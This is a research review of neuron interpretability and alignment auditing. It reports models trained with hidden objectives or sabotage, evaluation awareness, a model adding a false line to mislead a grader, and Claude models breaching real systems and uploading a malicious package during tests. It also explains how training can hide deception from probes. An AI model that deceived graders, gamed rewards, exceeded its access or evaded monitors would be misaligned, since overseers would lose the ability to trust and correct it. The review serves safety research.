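Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to a process he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing starts to detect something related to it, and then something related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". To someone who saw only the trained model, the letters and the phrase would look unrelated.

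Almost any two concepts can be connected by some chain of associations, so a chain that a researcher thinks of afterwards is weak evidence. Watching the neuron acquire each meaning in turn during training is stronger evidence. Cammarata says he has seen this pattern everywhere he has looked. When he retrained InceptionV1 with its original design and followed the least legible neurons he could find, they also spread into neighboring concepts.

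Even so, a chain of closely related steps can end far from where it started. A researcher who wants to know when the neuron fires must still discover that it fires on "do it yourself", which can't be guessed from the description "iy". Recursive generalization makes a neuron's contents less arbitrary, but they may still be hard to list completely.

A model could have superposition even if its neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, at least in models using most of their capacity. The stream needs more compression because it has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. If each MLP in a 20-layer model has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, the model has 80 neurons per dimension. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere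 would cause too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worthwhile. As further evidence, Linsefors cites Bushnaq and colleagues, who decomposed a language model's weights and found fewer active parts in its MLPs than it had MLP neurons, though that model had only four layers. If Linsefors is right, researchers may still need dictionaries to interpret the stream, even if they can read the neurons directly.

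### Counting a neuron's jobs

For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary estimates from Qwen3-32B. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles", because they have opposite effects on the residual stream.

| Share of neuron poles | What they do |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2 to 4% | Not yet understood |

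He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. Counting each pole of a neuron as a separate unit makes the figures more favorable, because a neuron that responds to legal contracts when positive and to birds when negative would count as two units with one function each.

The figures also depend on how many weak activations one includes. A neuron for the *Titanic* fires weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump fires weakly on MAGA hats. Cammarata counts these as related offshoots. In other cases, the tool used to judge the neurons made them look mixed. It used only the text before a token, so it did not detect that the *Titanic* neuron was often predicting the word "boat".

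Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of the neurons in the sets he examined more closely are not arbitrary mixtures, though these samples were small. He doesn't think a single score is very important and says he kept a rough number because early readers felt lost without one.

### Removing, predicting and simulating

Tigges and colleagues ran more formal tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Another expert, the shared expert, processes every token.

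They first tested how many neurons the model needs at once. On each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts of each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%. A loss of 2.00, for example, would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall by about 6%.

An average can hide large effects on a few tokens. This entire rise could come from one token in 100 if the loss on those tokens went up by 5.8, meaning the probability of the correct token fell to about 1/330 of its former value. A small percentage rise in loss can also represent a lot of learning, as it did in the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Weak activations matter little for typical predictions, but this test doesn't rule out that they matter for rare behavior.

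Next, Tigges and colleagues examined how each neuron works within circuits. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and how later ones use its output, then grouped firings with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode or one that accounted for the vast majority of their effect. Some were polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Ranking modes by their overall effect places a mode that matters once in a million tokens near the bottom, even if a safety researcher is looking for it, though the ranking is reasonable for describing ordinary behavior.

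They then had AI agents experiment on the neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy comparison. If a neuron fires only on "Colorado", the description "American states" will distinguish most passages that activate it from random ones, but it will wrongly predict that the neuron fires on a passage about Utah.

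The accuracy would also be less impressive if the judge had to search ordinary text. Suppose the judge is right about 95% of the passages that activate a neuron and 95% of those that don't, and one passage in 1,000 activates it. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so only about 2% of the flagged passages would actually activate the neuron.

Tigges and colleagues ran a stricter test, which measured the effect on the model. They ablated a neuron, then replaced its activations with ones simulated from its description. For strong activations, this reversed 73% of the reversible damage, which is only part of the total. If ablation raises the loss by 0.010 and a simulation could reverse at most 0.008 of this, a score of 73% means that it reversed 0.0058. The score is still more informative than a correlation, because a description scores well only if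 it captures activations that the model uses.

The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Because the passages were new, this is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that activates the neurons, but it provides little evidence about what else might activate them.

Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Stronger activations were also easier to describe, so the descriptions are most reliable where the neurons have most of their effect. The middle range remains largely unexplained.

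### What neurons contribute

Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons output rather than what activates them. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so it may contribute one concept even when many kinds of text activate it. For example, one neuron promotes "John" in unrelated contexts. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers.

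Facts were spread across more neurons, so Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented related concepts. Researchers can therefore interpret individual neurons' contributions to an answer, but they have to consider many of them together.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons with other tools on practical tasks. They selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, without labeled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons may therefore be a convenient starting point when no labels exist.

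### More neurons in larger models

Tigges and colleagues got their sparsity result from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured how many of the strongest neurons to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed on each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The table shows the four families of dense models, which have ordinary MLPs instead of experts.

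| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons per token | Growth in neurons per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The number of neurons per token grew more slowly than the number of parameters in every family. Part of the growth may come from the test's limit, which is 2.9% of the model's original loss. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so their limit is stricter and takes more neurons to meet.

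The falling share means that a larger fraction of neurons can be ignored on a given input. It doesn't make a complete explanation easier, because the number of neurons that remain is still rising. These numbers are compatible with the circuits of about 100 neurons that Arora and colleagues found, because those circuits account for one choice between two forms of a word, while the 286,000 neurons preserve the model's predictions as a whole.

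inneratom-ai also found that the original figure of 7.8% leaves out the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues had not ablated. Counting its neurons, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active ones. Ranking all the neurons together is more efficient, and then the model needs 12%.

Mixture-of-experts routing can also make neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron in an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends to that expert, so it may seem to respond to few words because it never receives most others. In two mixture-of-experts models, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made neurons look almost as selective. The model in the Goodfire study may be different, because token identity affects its routing much less.

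### The replies

Cammarata's essay was widely read, and one researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year. According to *Media Monitor*, the specialists cited in *MIT Technology Review* were more reserved. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall state of interpretability.

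Potts's description fits the essay, which Cammarata himself calls a working hypothesis, better than it fits the experiments Goodfire published three weeks after the article. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. A neuron may have one main job that nobody has identified, and someone who knows the jobs of many neurons may still not know how they combine to produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far, and says how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

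testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which texts Goodfire had used. People want interpretability partly to anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so explanations that work on ordinary text may not help where they are most needed. The post suggests testing them on nonsense, on tokens that make models behave strangely, on jailbreaks, on system prompts, and on invented patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a simple baseline, which is that an explanation should predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does.

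### From descriptions to computations

The dispute would be easier to settle if researchers tested whether descriptions of neurons can be combined to predict a whole computation. Testing each description separately is not enough. In network A from the XOR example, whose output is h1 − 2·h2, the description "at least one input is on" correctly predicts in all four cases whether h1 fires. But when both inputs are on, counting each firing neuron as 1 gives 1 − 2 = −1, while the network's actual output is 0.

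Small errors can also accumulate. If three neurons pass a signal along in sequence and each description preserves 73% of it, about 39% is left. In a real circuit, the errors might partly cancel or the loss might be greater, so researchers have to measure the combined effect.

A good test would give someone the descriptions of a circuit's neurons and the weights that connect them, then ask them to predict the model's output on new inputs and after new interventions. Gao and colleagues did something similar when they predicted that long lists would mislead their bracket-matching circuit, but they had trained that model to be sparse. On an ordinary model, researchers could run the test with neurons and again with transcoder features to see which give better predictions for the same amount of work. If each neuron's description passes its own test but the descriptions together predict the output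 poorly, researchers could restore the weak activations and see whether the predictions improve. If they don't, the missing information is more likely to be in how the neurons act together.

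## Interpretability in audits of language models, 2025 to 2026

In an alignment audit, auditors investigate whether a model has hidden goals or harmful tendencies. They often don't know what they are looking for, so they need methods that suggest explanations as well as methods that test them. They can practice on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw. In an auditing game, one group trains the model organism and another tries to find the flaw without being told what it is.

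### A model with a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game that Marks and others ran with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, which scores responses by imitating human judgments. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They trained Haiku on documents that presented these biases as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to conceal its reason for doing so. The finished model also exploited the other five, so it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly.

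Four teams investigated the model, three of them with access to its training data. After an open-ended period, each team received one example of the model's odd behavior and had to explain it and list other behaviors with the same cause. The three teams with training data succeeded, and the fourth failed. The decisive step was finding the small set of documents about reward-model biases.

One researcher on the best-performing team used an SAE to find these documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model the text "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. One feature responded most strongly to the documents about reward-model biases. The prompt and the documents are both about AI systems behaving badly, and an ordinary search for training documents with a similar meaning worked equally well, so the SAE may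 not have revealed something the model was hiding.

The SAE did better when the investigation started from the behavior. Searching the training data for text similar to an omelette recipe with chocolate returns only more recipes. But while the model wrote such a recipe, features for reward-model biases were active alongside those for cooking. Switching the bias features on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate, which neither the search nor the list of active features could show.

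Four teams are too few to rank the methods, and a real flaw may not have a small set of documents that explains it. Some of the clues were also available without interpreting activations. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares models' output logits to find the words that fine-tuning affected most. On this model organism, those words included "Kotlin" and "chocolate", each part of one of the biases, and "AI", the biases' common subject.

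### Agents as auditors

A person can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic reported an agent that can play repeatedly. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It often failed because it kept pursuing an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both important to this result. But the agents succeeded only with an SAE trained on the same data as the model organism, and failed with one whose training data lacked the documents about reward-model biases. The successful SAE may therefore have been little more than a complicated way to search those documents.

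Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on generic data. They gave the SAE and the NLA's verbalizer to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and varied which of the model organism's training data the agent could search.

| Data the agent could search | Effect of adding the verbalizer | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable improvement |
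| Pretraining data only, including the documents | No improvement | No reliable improvement |
| All training data | Higher success rate | No reliable improvement |

Agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than those that could search all the training data. The agents with full access mostly searched data from the later stages of training, where they expected the flaw to have arisen. Agents restricted to the pretraining data found the documents almost immediately, and the verbalizer was of little use to them.

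In a typical successful audit without training data, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and ran the verbalizer on the response. The explanations described the chocolate as an example of known reward-model biases. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Agents did not find significantly more odd behaviors with the verbalizer, so it mainly helped to explain those they had already noticed.

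The success rates depend partly on how much evidence from the model's internals the researchers thought was enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports using a rubric adapted from the earlier study. The original rubric gave too little credit for evidence from internals, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a clause to credit it, adjusted the rubric until the grades matched their own judgments of 22 reports, and then kept it unchanged for all runs. This was reasonable, since a report can identify the objective without finding the documents.

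The verbalizer also started as a copy of the model organism, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fictional biases, and it could have drawn on that knowledge when it received an activation about chocolate. An auditor would still learn the root cause, but the explanation would not show that the activation itself represented reward-model biases. The explanations also depended on the layer. NLAs trained on activations from two thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

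### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

Testing a tool on one model organism can't show whether it works in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Some models learned their behavior from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The team then trained them all not to confess.

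An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the hidden behavior.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuations of many varied texts, without a chat format | 58.0% |
| Many messages that the model wrote in the user's role | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose opening words were chosen in advance | 51.6% |
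| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries and transcripts from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not use activations. Each had a helper model write a varied set of inputs, and when the agent had to write the inputs itself, these tools did no better than ordinary chat. SAEs and the logit lens helped little with any type of model. Activation oracles and one kind of steering did better than chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviors.

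The results also depended on how the models had been trained. The five tools that use activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. With the stronger training, which explicitly penalized confessions, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. Testing a tool only on the easiest models would therefore overstate its usefulness.

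The agent often had good evidence but failed to use it. For example, in models that cheat on programming problems by hardcoding the test answers, the SAE found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering toward honesty was misleading because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

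An SAE did help in some cases. With chat alone, the agent identified one model's skepticism toward AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE, whose features pointed to AI governance, it succeeded in 8. But it succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two of the tools that use no activations.

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that flaws introduced by narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces in a model than flaws that arise in ordinary training. They also cite an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which chatting with models was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed. Prompting may therefore work less well on other kinds of concealment.

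Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had a person and an auditing agent audit five models together. The pair caught all three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag the two benign ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, and audits are easier when a model doesn't hide its aims.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

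Interpretability is more clearly useful in audits when a model's text leaves out something auditors need to know. An important example is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, the result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model finds out that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and in one transcript its written reasoning did not mention a test. But the verbalizer's explanations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

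Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the verbalizer to measure awareness of being tested across 16 evaluations. They ran it on 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any of the explanations. The share of transcripts showing awareness exceeded 5% on 10 evaluations, including 7 in which the model never mentioned being tested.

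A transcript counts if the grader flags just one of its 50 explanations, so the measure is sensitive to mistakes. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, independently each time, it would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. Real conversations are therefore an essential comparison. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic employees using Claude to write code, the method flagged two, and both were about designing evaluations.

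No one can observe what a model believes, so the researchers also checked whether the measure changed when it should. They steered the model toward and away from evaluation awareness on six evaluations, and the measured rate rose and fell as expected on all six. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, for example by presenting a chemistry problem as a request from someone working in a lab. The measured rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

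These checks support the claim that the verbalizer detects a representation of being tested, but they do not establish that its percentages are accurate. On the blackmail test, the verbalizer detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in words. Randomly sampled tokens often fell outside the short passage where the model mentioned a test, and explanations of tokens right beside that passage did not reveal the awareness either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

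To test whether evaluation awareness affects behavior, Anthropic's researchers suppressed representations of it in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Misaligned behavior became somewhat more common in some tests, which is evidence that the model's good behavior depended partly on recognizing that it was being tested.

### Explaining odd behavior in Claude

Auditors have also used verbalizers to investigate particular incidents. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, but the verbalizer's explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned the language of the reply well before the model used it and rarely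 mentioned other foreign languages.

This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they searched the training data and found such examples. These are good independent evidence about how the behavior arose in training, but they don't establish that representing the user as Russian caused a particular reply. Testing that would require suppressing the representation and seeing whether the model answered in English.

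Researchers checked the mechanism more directly in a second case. They had Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The verbalizer's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers did not think it had planned to deceive.

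An attribution graph supported this account. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the problem, before it used the tool. When the model gave its final answer, it attended to both its own result and the tool's, but more strongly to its own. The graph therefore gave evidence about both what the model represented and how it produced the answer.

The evidence is weaker for Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model used a macro (a shortcut that runs a series of commands) in a task that prohibited them, and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. According to the verbalizer, the model was considering how to mislead a grader, though the model never mentioned this in its output.

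Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed this up with the experiment in which Opus 4.6 chose even numbers for a reward, and steering changed its choices. It shows that a verbalizer can detect an unspoken reward that affects behavior, but the task was much simpler and the model was not Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training in February, partly because the model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. This behavior shows that the model sometimes wrote for an imagined grader, but it does not establish why the model added the false line about macros.

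### Predicting what would change a behavior

If a reading of a model's activations explains the model's behavior, it should help predict when the model would have behaved differently. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this on thousands of unexpected behaviors in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. In one case, a Gemma model made a coding error that seemed to come from misleading parameter names. An agent edited the prompt, for example by renaming the parameters, and measured how often the behavior occurred in 30 new responses.

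Another agent, usually built on Claude Opus 4.8, read the original transcript and predicted whether a given edit would change the behavior. Some versions of this agent could also make five calls to an activation oracle, a verbalizer or an SAE. None of them predicted better than the version that only read the transcript. This result held for two target models and for predictors from three model families, even after repeated attempts to get the agents to use the tools better.

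The tools sometimes helped, but at other times they missed the relevant information or misled the agent. Their output almost always described both the behavior and the part of the prompt that might have caused it, but both were usually already visible in the transcript. The output almost never stated that one caused the other.

Most of the behaviors were simpler than those in system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Auditors also often want to know what a model represented, which this test does not measure. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that a claim about what a model believed often implies a claim about what caused its behavior. For example, if auditors report that a model bypassed a restriction because it considered this legitimate, the finding is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have respected the restriction. Karvonen and colleagues regard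 such causal claims as only suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations. They also note that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tools with just reading the transcript.

### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

Anthropic had to combine these kinds of evidence after its models attacked real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during tests. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a setup error had left it open. The models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning, so the company at first thought they had believed it was one.

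In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and revised this view, attributing the attacks to reckless behavior and biased interpretation of evidence as well as to the faulty setup. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed this, because they accepted its claim that the environment was simulated.

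The investigators used two tools, the verbalizer and the template lens, to look for unstated doubts. In 234 actions, the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the verbalizer's explanations indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text did not. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word. It registered words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

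Anthropic calls this evidence weakly suggestive. Verbalizers produce many false statements, and an explanation might mention a real network only because the model had just read output from one. Neither tool can show whether a doubt would have changed the model's behavior.

The investigators showed each tool output from the incident to a separate copy of Mythos 5, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognize the evidence that the systems were real, but the earlier part of the transcript affected how it interpreted that evidence.

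The researchers also edited the transcript just before the model committed to uploading the package, then let it continue. With stronger evidence of a real network, the model said the target might be real about 88% of the time, up from 11%, but it acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time in both cases. When a line of output explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet, the model stopped trying to upload the package by that route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. These experiments show that the model's stated uncertainty had little influence on its actions, which the readings of its activations could not establish.

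Another incident involved an unreleased research model. When asked whether it would continue if it knew its target was real, it said in 225 of 300 responses that it would not attack real targets, but in 210 of those it carried on with its task. The verbalizer repeatedly described 10 of the 210 as rationalizations. The investigators also looked at responses in which the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped, and found no reliable sign of rationalization. But only 15 of the 225 responses did not continue the task. At a rate of 10 in 210, fewer than one rationalization would be expected among 15 responses, so finding none would be weak evidence of a difference between the two groups.

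Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR will have access to other transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information with it.

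## Why few findings strengthen a safety argument

Finding one flaw in a model is useful, but a developer deciding whether to release the model has to justify the conclusion that it won't cause serious harm. Companies in aviation and nuclear power write this kind of justification down as a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues recommended the same for advanced AI in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. It specifies the system, the setting and what "safe enough" means, and sets out the evidence and how it leads to the conclusion.

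In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues describe four kinds of safety argument that a developer could make. The first three are that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the safeguards around it are strong enough to prevent one, and that the model could cause one but is trustworthy. The fourth is for future systems that people can no longer assess, where developers may have to rely on AI advisers that have proved credible.

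Developers can rely mostly on testing to support claims that a model is unable to cause harm or that safeguards would prevent it from doing so. Interpretability is most useful for supporting claims that a model is trustworthy, because a model that behaves well out of honesty may produce the same text as one that behaves well because it expects to be watched.

Some developers now write safety arguments. Anthropic publishes risk reports, and OpenAI introduced safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), along with a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

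### From a representation to a claim about behavior

Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activations that seems to represent deception, and a probe along this direction detects nothing during testing. To conclude that the model will not deceive people in deployment, they have to show five things:

1. The reading is correct, so the direction represents deception and not something that usually accompanies it.
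2. It covers every form of deception that matters.
3. It works in situations unlike the ones used to build and test it.
4. It survives training that might hide the signal without removing the behavior.
5. It adds to what behavioral tests already show.

If the probe adds nothing to behavioral tests, interpretability hasn't strengthened the safety argument, though the argument may still be sound. If any of the other four conditions fails, a negative result from the probe is weak evidence.

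Researchers have had the most success showing that a reading is correct. Editing the board in a model's activations changed its Othello moves, and swapping "spider" for "ant" changed a model's answer from 8 legs to 6. The evidence is weaker for readings of deception. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe distinguished false answers from answers that merely disobeyed an instruction, but *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* found that a direction can detect deception without controlling it.

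No finding comes close to covering every form of deception. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (Google DeepMind's interpretability team, 2025) gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model explicitly plans to lie. It would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss strategic deception. Many deception probes are trained on false answers to questions, but an agent can leave a security flaw out of its summary without stating anything false. Nobody has a complete list of the forms deception can take, so no set of tests can establish that a probe covers them all.

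Several probes have worked on new kinds of input, such as unfamiliar jailbreaks and new characters with false beliefs. But deployment can differ from the tests much more than the tests differ from each other, for example when an agent works for hours with tools and other agents. The verbalizer's readings from the cybersecurity incidents came from this kind of work, and Anthropic considered them only weakly suggestive.

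To see how training might hide a signal, suppose a model's activations have two dimensions, and it represents an intended lie as (2, 0). A lie-detecting probe reads the first coordinate. If developers penalize high probe scores during training, the model can bring its score to zero either by becoming honest or by representing the lie as (0, 2) and learning to read the second coordinate in its later layers.

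Even if developers never train against the probe directly, they may still select for a hidden signal by training several versions of a model and keeping the one with the lowest probe score. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi raises a similar concern about Anthropic's alignment assessments, which is that a company that knows what it will measure is likely to manage it. Dingeto's experiments are somewhat encouraging because they used training to keep chosen facts readable, but the model was small and under no pressure to hide those facts.

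Interpretability has often failed to add to behavioral tests. In AuditBench, the most successful tools did not use activations, and agents that could use interpretability tools predicted changes in a model's behavior no better than agents that only read the transcript. The clearest exception is evaluation awareness, where interpretability showed that behavioral tests alone had made a model look better than it was. DeepMind's team recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behavior in Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0%, but rose to about 8% when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness.

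This result was important, but it weakened the case that the model was safe. Results that strengthen such a case are much harder to find.

### Finding a flaw and showing there is none

One confirmed case of deception refutes the claim that a model never deceives, but no number of honest answers can prove it, because the next answer may be different. A detector can therefore be good enough to catch a model deceiving but not good enough to show that the model never deceives.

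Suppose a probe scans a million transcripts, of which 100 contain deception. It catches 95% of the deceptive transcripts and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Innocent | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one flagged transcript in 106 is deceptive. The probe is still very useful to an investigator, who can find 95 cases by reading about 10,000 transcripts instead of a million. But a system that blocked everything the probe flagged would stop 9,999 tasks that involved no deception.

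A second detector with the same error rates could check the flagged transcripts. If the two made mistakes independently, about 90 deceptive transcripts and 100 innocent ones would remain flagged. But two probes trained on similar data would probably share many of their mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

The five missed transcripts matter most to someone who wants to show that the model doesn't deceive. In practice, that person doesn't know how many transcripts were missed, if any.

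Now suppose a detector finds nothing in 3,000 independent cases. If a fraction p of the model's cases are deceptive, and the detector catches a share s of those, the chance of finding nothing is

(1 − s·p)^3000

The 95% upper bound is the rate of deception at which the detector would have a 5% chance of finding no cases in 3,000 samples. At higher rates, that chance is smaller. The bound is approximately 3 / (3000·s), where s is the fraction of deceptive cases the detector catches. This is about 1 in 1,000 for a perfect detector, 2 in 1,000 for one that misses half the cases, and 1 in 100 for one that catches a tenth. A detector that catches none gives no bound.

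Even 1 in 1,000 is a high rate for a widely used model, since it would allow 1,000 deceptive cases in every million tasks. To lower the bound to one in a million, a perfect detector would have to find nothing in about 3 million independent cases, and rewordings of the same scenario are not independent.

The value of s is also uncertain. Researchers can measure it on model organisms, but a probe that catches 95% of the lies they trained into a model may catch far fewer of the lies that arise in ordinary training.

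Anthropic encountered the same asymmetry when it searched transcripts, rather than activations, for cybersecurity incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents but missed a fourth, which was in another set of transcripts with internet access that the search had left out.

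The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four known incidents again is encouraging, but a search that misses half of all incidents would do so 1 time in 16. The known incidents may also be easier to find than the rest.

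Evaluation awareness further reduces the value of clean results. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports high evaluation-awareness scores on 43% of transcripts from its automated behavioral audit, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the interpretability readings linked the awareness to something the model chose to do.

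If the detector finds nothing in 3,000 cases, but 43% of them provide no evidence about how the model behaves outside tests, only 1,710 informative cases remain. The upper bound for a perfect detector then rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.75 in 1,000. This bound also depends on the remaining cases resembling real use.

cheema's main objection is that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behavior, either in direction or in size. Without one, readers can't tell how much to discount the clean results.

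### What Anthropic's risk reports rely on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Its argument about misalignment has eight main claims, none of which is about interpretability. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains how they fit together. Anthropic divides the main risk into three parts: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears on a wide range of inputs, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. Each part is a product:

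risk = probability × expected harm if it occurs × share of harm not prevented

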